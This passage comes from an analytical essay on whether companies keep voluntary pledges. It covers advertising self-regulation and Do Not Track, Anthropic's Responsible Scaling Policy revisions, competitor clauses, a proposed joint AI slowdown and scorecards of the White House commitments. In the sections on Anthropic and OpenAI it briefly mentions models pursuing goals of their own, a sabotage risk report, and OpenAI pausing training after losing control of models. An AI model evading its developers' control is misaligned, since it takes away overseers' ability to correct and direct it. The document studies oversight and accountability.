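Routine clean-air inspections helped these facilities keep their pledges. AI developers have never faced anything like them, though Illinois's audits will come closer.

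### Online advertising after 2000

American online advertisers promised to regulate themselves when they had reason to fear a law, but that fear soon passed. In 1999 the FTC invited companies that tracked people across websites to discuss self-regulation. The companies formed the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), whose members promised to give people notice and a way to opt out, and not to target ads using identifiable information about such things as a person's sensitive medical conditions.

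In July 2000 the FTC praised these principles but also asked Congress for a law. The members accounted for more than 90 percent of the industry by revenue, but the FTC warned that self-regulation could not deal with bad actors, new entrants or companies that dropped out. Congress did not pass the law. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said a law was not necessary, according to eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation* (2001). He preferred to enforce existing laws, and CBS News (2001) reported that his plans included a 50 percent increase in the FTC's resources for consumer privacy.

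In *The Network Advertising Initiative*, Dixon (2007) reconstructed the group's membership from archived copies of its website. From 2002 the group also had associate members, who did not have to follow its principles.

| November | Full members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 10 | None |
| 2000 | 12 | None |
| 2001 | 5, one of them suspended | None |
| 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| 2003 | 2 | 2 |
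| 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| 2005 | 7 | 17 |
| 2006 | 8 | 17 |

Dixon, who runs the World Privacy Forum, a consumer research group, concluded that the industry supported self-regulation only when alternatives were being considered. The dates only partly fit this. Most of the fall in membership came before Muris's speech or within about a month of it, although the threat may have been fading since Congress failed to act in 2000. The dot-com crash was also putting advertising companies out of business, and others merged. Membership had begun to recover by 2004, well before the FTC held another workshop on the subject in November 2007.

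The companies that survived provide better evidence for Dixon's view. L90 and 24/7 Media were both full members in November 2001. A year later both were associate members, which kept them linked to the group but exempt from its rules. Outside checks weakened as well. TRUSTe, which handled complaints about members and was itself an associate member in 2005, gradually published less about those complaints, and its reports stopped mentioning them from September 2006.

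The Network Advertising Initiative later recovered and grew to more than 100 companies. But anyone relying on its promise in 2002 would have found only two companies still bound by it.

### Do Not Track

The industry made another promise at the White House on 23 February 2012. It concerned Do Not Track, a signal that a web browser can send to ask websites not to track its user. The White House said leading companies were "committing to use Do Not Track technology" in most major browsers, as quoted by the web standards body W3C (2012). They were to do so within nine months, according to the law firm Wiley's *White House Announces Consumer Bill of Rights*.

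The advertisers read out a narrower promise at the event, from the Digital Advertising Alliance, a group of trade associations that included the NAI. Mastria (2013), the Alliance's managing director, described its terms to a Senate committee in *A Status Update on the Development of Voluntary Do-Not-Track Standards*. The Alliance would honour the signal only if users had turned it on themselves and the browser had explained its effect to them, including that companies might still collect some data. Companies could still collect data for purposes such as market research and product development.

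Microsoft then released a version of Internet Explorer with the signal on by default. Mozilla gave Firefox users a box to tick but did not explain that companies could still collect some data. Mastria told the senators that both companies had supported the White House agreement and then departed from it, and that this had prevented the Alliance from carrying out its plan by the end of 2012. He added that people could already opt out through the Alliance's website, and that more than a million had used its tools in the previous year.

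Meanwhile, a W3C working group was trying to agree on how websites should respond to the signal. In July 2013 it rejected a proposal from the Alliance that would have let companies keep collecting general information about users' interests, according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013). The Alliance left in September. In his letter of withdrawal, Mastria (2013) complained that after two years the group still had no definition of "tracking", and that one of its chairs had ignored the group's procedures. The NAI left too, arguing in *It Is Time to Move On from the W3C “Do Not Track” Process* that a few participants with competitive interests would control any standard the group produced.

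The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group in the talks, argues in *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3* that the work would have finished a year earlier if Google, Yahoo and the advertising giants had really wanted to give consumers more control.

The industry's complaints about the W3C process are credible, because some privacy advocates shared them. One advocate, Jonathan Mayer, had already resigned because he saw no viable path to consensus. The Alliance was also right that its promise did not cover a signal that Microsoft had switched on by default. But neither of the promise's two conditions required the W3C to reach agreement, so the deadlock there was a poor reason to ignore signals from users who had made an informed choice.

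The promise cost advertisers little as long as few people used the signal. Perkins Coie reported that the Alliance made its July proposal in response to rising use of Do Not Track. The condition about defaults therefore let advertisers out of the promise just when keeping it would have become expensive. A bill on Do Not Track was before the Senate when Mastria testified, but Congress never passed it.

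### From promise to statute

A voluntary promise can fail and still become the template for a law. California requires businesses to honour browser signals that opt people out of the sale of their data. A law enacted in October 2025 also requires browsers to offer such a signal by 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026). Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians* attributes the failure of Do Not Track to a lack of enforcement, which the new rules provide. The browser law also partly keeps the advertisers' condition that users should choose for themselves, since it requires a setting "configurable by a consumer", according to Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). But the browser requirement will take effect nearly 15 years after the White House event.

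AI safety frameworks became law much faster. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after it and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks, and in May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to do the same. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. The legislature noted in the law that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting enough.

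The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, called for a code of practice on how developers of general-purpose models could meet their duties under the Act. The code's safety chapter followed in July 2025. Under it, developers of the most capable models are expected to have a framework much like those that companies had already written. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses still has to satisfy the European Commission that it complies with the Act. This is close to what the FTC wanted for online advertising in 2000, a voluntary scheme backed by law.

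Legislators who copy an industry's promises can also copy their weaknesses. SB 53, for example, lets a developer rewrite its own framework. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The voluntary frameworks probably made SB 53 easier to pass by showing that its main requirement was practical. They may also have made SB 1047 look less necessary, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. The possibility that a promise will become law is a reason to welcome it, but it does not make the company more likely to keep the promise in the meantime.

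### Estimating the threat

An observer judging a promise made to head off a law should first estimate the chance that the law would pass today. A bill is a stronger threat if it has cleared a committee or one chamber, if both parties support it, and if the governor or president seems willing to sign it. California's SB 1047 passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it. The observer should also estimate what the final law would require, because a company has less reason to offer much if legislators are likely to weaken a strict bill.

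The next estimate is how strong the threat of regulation will be when the company has to act. In Congress and in California, bills that have not passed die at the end of a two-year session, and their sponsors have to start again. An election or a new agency head can remove the threat even sooner, as happened with online advertising in 2001. A promise to start testing in 18 months may therefore fall due after the threat has gone. If the company has to act before the vote, legislators can see what it has done before they decide.

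A threat that has faded may also return, so the observer should ask who could revive it and how quickly. Congress never passed a Do Not Track law, but California eventually did. An attorney general can act faster than a legislature, though often only under laws that do not cover the broken promise itself. California's attorney general is also helping to promote a new AI bill, which makes the threat there easier to revive. A federal law that overrode state laws would prevent many of the people who could revive a threat from doing so. A company that offers a promise in return for such a law may be removing its main reason to keep the promise.

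An observer can use these estimates to forecast whether an insincere developer will keep its promise. In the testing example, the bill has a 50 percent chance of passing today, and an insincere developer will keep a four-week promise only if that chance is still at least one in three when the tests fall due. If the observer puts the probability of that at 40 percent, the developer also has a 40 percent chance of running the tests, leaving aside reputation and other penalties. The developer would keep a six-week promise only if the bill's chance of passing had not fallen at all, and the observer might put the probability of that at 20 percent.

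## Promises made in a race with competitors

A legislative threat often fades after a company makes a promise, but competition tends to intensify. Even a developer that sincerely promises to slow down for safety may drop the promise as rivals catch up and the reward for being first grows.

### How a sincere promise fails

Suppose developers A and B have each promised two months of safety tests before releasing their next model. If only one skips the tests, it takes a lead, and the other loses as much as the first gains. Each developer that skips also creates a risk of accidents that costs both of them $30 million on average, counting the public harm that a conscientious developer wants to avoid. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, in millions of dollars.

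| | Lead worth 20 | Lead worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A skips, B tests | −10, −50 | 20, −80 |
| A tests, B skips | −50, −10 | −80, 20 |
| Both skip | −60, −60 | −60, −60 |

When the lead is worth $20 million, A does better by testing, no matter what B does. If B tests, A loses nothing instead of $10 million, and if B skips, A loses $50 million instead of $60 million. A can therefore sincerely promise to test. When the lead is worth $50 million, each company does better by skipping, no matter what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip and each ends up $60 million worse off than if both had tested.

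A has the same managers and values in both columns, and cares just as much about accidents. It would have kept its promise voluntarily when the lead was small, but now it wouldn't. An observer who correctly judged A to be sincere when it made the promise would still be wrong to rely on the promise later.

In this example, A stops testing when the tests put more than $30 million at stake. That can happen because the market grows or because B gets closer. If being first is worth $200 million and the tests give B a 10 percent chance of overtaking A, A has $20 million at stake. That rises to $50 million if B's chance increases to 25 percent, or if the chance stays at 10 percent but being first is now worth $500 million. A penalty for breaking the promise only delays the breach, because competition keeps raising G, the gain from a breach, while the penalty stays the same. With an expected penalty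 of $10 million, A would test until it had $40 million at stake.

Concern about safety can be part of why a developer drops its promise to slow down. If developer A thinks its competitor B is careless, it will see B's lead as dangerous in itself, which makes falling behind worse. A may make this argument honestly, but a developer that cared only about money would make it too, so hearing it should barely change an observer's opinion of A.

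### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can also promise to test only if its rivals do. Suppose A commits to copying whatever B does. B must then choose between both developers testing, which gives it 0, and both skipping, which gives it −60, so it tests even when the lead is worth 50.

For this to work, A must be able to see what B has done in time to respond, and B must believe that A will keep its side of the deal. Once B has started its tests, A could gain 20 by skipping its own, so A must either face an expected penalty of at least 20 for skipping them or value B's cooperation in later rounds at least that much.

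A conditional promise may also never take effect. If A and B each promise to test once the other has started, both can skip the tests forever without breaking their promises. The condition is harder to satisfy when there are more rivals. If A is 90 percent sure that each of four rivals is testing, and the four act independently, it is only 66 percent sure that all of them are. To be 90 percent sure of all four, it would need to be more than 97 percent sure of each. Outsiders can seldom be that sure of what happens inside an AI company.

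An insincere developer can easily make a conditional promise if it expects the condition to fail, because it doesn't expect to have to keep the promise. A developer shows its sincerity better by helping to bring the condition about, such as by letting rivals verify its own tests or supporting a law that would bind everyone.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The best-documented case of a promise changing under competition is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to have the right level in place before its models became dangerous enough to need it. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic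 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) already had a narrow exit clause. Williams and Freund trace how it changed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. From October 2024 the clause also covered ordinary competitors. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, the rival's actions also had to pose a serious risk to the world, so that Anthropic would add little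 to the risk by lowering its own safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the changes.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind, with an emergency exception |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for competitors; regular evaluations every six months instead of three |
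| 2.1 | March 2025 | New and more detailed thresholds |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to cover sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause; separate lists of company plans and industry recommendations |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors |
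| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Still the current version in early December |

Anthropic made some of the smaller changes just as a requirement began to cause trouble. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. In the same update, it doubled the interval between evaluations, saying that this would avoid rushed work. It also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. Anthropic considered the risk from the late evaluations minimal and the change to the security standard minor, and it may well have been right about both. But the two changes were early evidence that the company would adjust the policy when it became inconvenient.

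Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals create similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. It also plans to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments".

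The recommendations are more demanding than Anthropic's own promises. At the highest threshold, they would require developers to protect their models from theft by the world's top state hackers and to argue convincingly that the models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to delay its own work for that purpose in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

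| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its lead |
| All competitors with such a model, or soon to have one, can argue convincingly that their risks are contained | To delay until it matches or exceeds their safety |
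| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise applies when no competitor is close behind, so a delay would sacrifice little. The second is a conditional promise like the one A made to B. Neither covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the most likely situation and the one in which Anthropic would be most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

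Version 3.0 may also be hard to enforce. California's SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its published framework, but Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, it might therefore risk little beyond its reputation.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

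Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. The research institute RAND has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says that defining the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of passing would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

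Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has also defended it in his own essays. By Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky thinks developers don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely. Williams and Freund describe another argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

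Events just before the rewrite support this argument, though they also support the critics. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that its models would pursue goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. The old threshold was hard to apply, but Anthropic also removed it just as its models were approaching it. In its favour, Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

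The critics' best argument is about what Anthropic let people believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Odysseus. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited from the impression that the policy was binding, because people relied partly on it when deciding whether to support the company or work there. Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move.

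Few of these critics think Anthropic should have kept the old policy merely because it had promised to. Habryka calls that policy unworkable and says abandoning it was right, but he wants the company held accountable for the broken promise. Mowshowitz thinks it was better to admit the change in advance than to break the policy quietly later, but he rejects the idea that version 3.0 was a natural extension of the earlier policy. The 2024 exception applied only if a rival had reached a danger threshold first, while version 3.0 lets Anthropic go ahead even if it is the first to reach one.

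Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but viewed it more favourably as they studied it. They compare three choices. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the exit clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they prefer. They had thought a pause unlikely in any case. Still, they fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the pause was binding, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without being as transparent.

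They also suggest unconditional promises that Anthropic could easily have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability. The collective action problem doesn't explain why those promises are missing, since neither would reduce Anthropic's lead much.

On the wording alone, Anthropic did not break its promise, because it had always reserved the right to amend the policy and did so before it had to pause. But the critics are right that Anthropic encouraged people to expect more than the wording guaranteed, and sympathetic readers such as Williams and Freund agree. An observer should therefore give little weight to what employees say a policy means when the company can rewrite it. Anthropic made the change openly, which counts in its favour mainly because it suggests that the company will also announce its next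 retreat.

The old policy had some effect. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical questions to meet the ASL-3 standard, which turned out to be manageable. The company dropped the promises that would have been much harder to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted this from their work on treaties, where the threat of retaliation could sustain small tariff cuts but not deep ones.

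### Competitor clauses in other companies' policies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make some of their commitments conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 says the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describe some measures as recommendations to the whole industry and say that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do.

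| Policy | What allows weaker safeguards | What the company has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival reaches a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The stronger safeguards are only recommendations unless Anthropic clearly leads or all its rivals are careful | Explain its decision in a Risk Report, sometimes with the approval of the board and the trust |
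| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | No set procedure |

OpenAI's clause is the firmest of the three now in force. It sets a high standard and allows exceptions, whereas Anthropic's now sets a lower one and promises more only in particular circumstances. OpenAI also has to announce any change, which would give outsiders a date and a decision to examine.

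But a promise to stay more protective than a careless rival can require very little. Suppose three developers test for ten, six and zero weeks, and the first two have promised only to do more than the least careful rival. Both could cut their tests to one week without breaking that promise. OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, is supposed to prevent this. But OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and each company can tell itself that its contribution is small.

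These clauses also make a company's promise depend on its least careful competitor, which may have promised nothing. Anyone who relies on OpenAI's safeguards therefore has to monitor the rest of the industry too.

### Talk of a joint slowdown

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies began to discuss slowing down together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Sam Altman had told OpenAI staff about the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company gives up less by slowing down when it is already struggling to serve its customers, so Altman's interest was weaker evidence that he was concerned about safety than it would otherwise have been.

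The next day, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four paying chatbot users sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' argument that the exchange was an illegal agreement to slow progress, which would make their subscriptions less valuable.

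American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. A company may still slow down on its own, even because it has seen a rival do so. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Four executives publicly supporting the same idea on the same day is some evidence of an agreement, but endorsing a general idea is very different from agreeing on who will delay what, and for how long.

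However the suit ends, it shows a problem with conditional promises. The promises most likely to work are specific and let each company verify that the others are complying, but they also look the most like illegal agreements. Lawyers will tend to advise their companies to stay vague, and no company will give up a lead in return for a vague promise.

Companies can also use antitrust law as an excuse, by saying they would slow down if the law let them talk to their rivals. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to permit some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work, which will make it harder for him to blame antitrust law if OpenAI does nothing. Antitrust law also doesn't stop any company from delaying its own models or letting inspectors in. The plaintiffs don't object to AI companies asking Congress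 or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A law that bound every developer would solve the problem of matching promises without requiring the companies to make a deal.

### What Anthropic gave up in November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for its rivals. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Deutscher (2026) reported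 in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that it planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work.

The steps differ a good deal in what they cost Anthropic.

| Step | When Anthropic pays | Why it might cost less than it seems |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | It had begun to pay before the announcement | It may have needed a gap between training runs anyway |
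| Pause general releases | Each week, in lost sales | It decides when to resume |
| Give outside evaluators access much like an employee's | For as long as they stay, in lost secrecy | It can end the arrangement |
| Move more than 100 engineers to safety | Once they move, in slower work on products | This was still a plan, and they could move back |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | After each model that advances the frontier | It calls the wait an experiment and decides which models count |
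| Stop if it concludes that AI can't be built safely | Perhaps never | The condition is its own opinion |

The delay is mostly a sunk cost, because Anthropic can't recover the weeks it has already lost. The release pause and the evaluators are closer to what Quek calls instalments, because they continue to burden Anthropic after the announcement. The evaluators matter most for later promises, because they make a breach easier to detect. Anthropic promised them in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says they have begun work. The essay's passing promise to stop is cheap talk.

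It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. On LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. That is plausible, because Anthropic's *Announcements* page dates the release of its models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November. Only the delay beyond a normal gap counts as a sacrifice, and outsiders don't have the training schedule. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose the pause if it were a sham. That is a fair argument against an outright lie, but a weaker one against a delay that was partly convenient.

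Even if the delay is real, it may do little for safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Anthropic's research continues while pretraining waits. The 14-day wait could do more. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months.

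Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He and the forecasters could both be right, because releasing a product six weeks late could lose Anthropic a great deal of business even if it delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The delay would then be fairly good evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices for safety, but it would do little to make anyone safer.

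The timing weakens that evidence somewhat. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay. An announcement before the sale would have been a stronger signal, because it might have lowered the price investors paid. The delay may have been innocent, since companies usually say as little as possible in public during a share offering. But Williams and Freund reported soon after the February rewrite that it had led some people to lose trust in Anthropic's commitments, so a visible sacrifice would have helped the company whether or not its leaders were sincere.

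Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The call does not restrict OpenAI until someone sets a limit. Deutscher reported that they also said OpenAI had taken a step with its next flagship model similar to Anthropic's delay. But OpenAI had already paused some of its training twice in 2026 after losing control of models. Because it had other reasons to go slowly, its delay is weaker evidence of restraint than Anthropic's.

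Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant sacrifice. Six weeks without pretraining probably falls short of that. He accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but adds that at other times it doesn't. Still, the delay was apparently voluntary. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay a model only if Anthropic clearly leads or all its close rivals are careful, and neither seems to have been true in November. The delay is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted than compliance with a binding rule would have been. It is much weaker evidence of what they will do with the next model, because the policy would not require them to wait if a careless rival were close behind.

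## Checking whether a pledge is being kept

Companies usually announce a promise loudly and drop it quietly, so an observer should decide what to look for as soon as the company makes the promise. The work has six steps:

1. Save the original text. Keep a dated copy and ask a public archive to store one too.
2. Split the pledge into items, each with one party, one action and one date.
3. Write down what would count as keeping or breaking each item. Anyone who does this later will be tempted to fit the standard to what the company did.
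4. Name who can see each item. It may be anyone with a browser, or only staff, auditors or a regulator.
5. Set dates for checking. If the pledge has no deadline, choose one. Add another date after the lawsuit, bill or share sale is over.
6. Record every amendment, with the old and new wording, the company's reason and whatever was about to fall due. Then judge the company against both versions.

Suppose a developer promises to run two months of safety tests before every release, to let the testing team block the release, and to publish the results within 30 days.

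| Item | Kept if | Broken if | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the results | A report with results is online by day 30 | No report is online on day 31 | Anyone |
| Test for two months | Dated logs cover two months of tests on the version released | The logs cover less time, or the developer changed the model after the tests | Staff and auditors |
| Let the team block a release | Written rules give it that power, and managers have respected every block | A manager has overruled a block | Staff and directors |

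The first item is the easiest to check and probably the least important. If the observer publishes a single score based on what outsiders can see, the developer can score well by posting thin reports on time.

Each item should be marked as kept, broken, amended, dropped without notice or unknown, and unknown items should not be counted as kept. A label such as "presumed compliant" can encourage readers to count them that way. Not For Private Gain gave that label to eight clauses of OpenAI's memorandum with California.

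### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed up that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. For example, one item covered the promise to empower trust and safety teams. A company earned the point if it identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

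The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models, and most of the points they got were automatic |
| Report on models publicly | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations |
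| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had a qualifying arrangement with the government |
| Red-team models (attack them to find flaws) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
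| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The paper has two averages for this commitment because it gives the software company Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another.

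These scores measure disclosure. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that companies can have good security reasons for silence. Suppose 60 percent of companies that protect their weights publish nothing about it, as do 95 percent of companies that don't protect them. An observer who initially thought a company was 50 percent likely to be keeping its promise should lower that to about 39 percent if the company is silent. A score of zero is therefore only weak evidence of a breach.

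High scores can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The wording also left a lot to the scorers' judgement. Two researchers scored every item separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, which the whole team then settled. An observer working alone would not discover how many of their judgements another careful reader would reverse. The text also had a large gap in its scope. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals had promised very little. The September version instead compared each new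 model with that company's previous best.

The companies that signed in July averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. This resembles the pattern among American electric utilities, where early joiners were more reliable. But the July group included the leading developers, and some of the promises made little sense for companies that mostly didn't build models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. They have no scores from before July 2023, so they can't tell how much any company changed because of its pledge.

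One recommendation is that companies report on each promise within about six months of making it. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments alongside what it says it has done to meet them. Such a page saves observers much searching, but the company chooses what goes on it.

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That promise was much easier to check. By METR's count, 12 companies had published frameworks by December 2025, including 10 of the original 16. The count does not measure whether the companies followed their frameworks.

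Even a pledge to publish a framework needs to be defined in advance. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit, but it applied only to future models not yet in development. The company said it would finish a revised version within three months and took about six. An observer who required a framework that applied to current models would have marked the pledge as broken in February, while one who required only a document would have marked it as kept.

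### Targets that disappeared

Companies can also stop mentioning a promise. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, looked at 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting carbon emissions ended in 2020. They found that 88 companies, just over 8 percent, had missed their targets, and that the targets of another 320, or 31 percent, had disappeared.

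When 2020 arrived, for example, the airline Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Because of the disappearances, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 8 percent, if all 320 companies met their targets without saying so, to 39 percent, if they all missed. It is probably closer to 39 percent, since a company that has met its target has good reason to say so.

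The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in stock prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings in response. An earlier version of the study, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, found that media sentiment and environmental ratings did improve when companies first reported their targets. Companies therefore benefited from announcing targets and faced no measurable penalty when they missed them.

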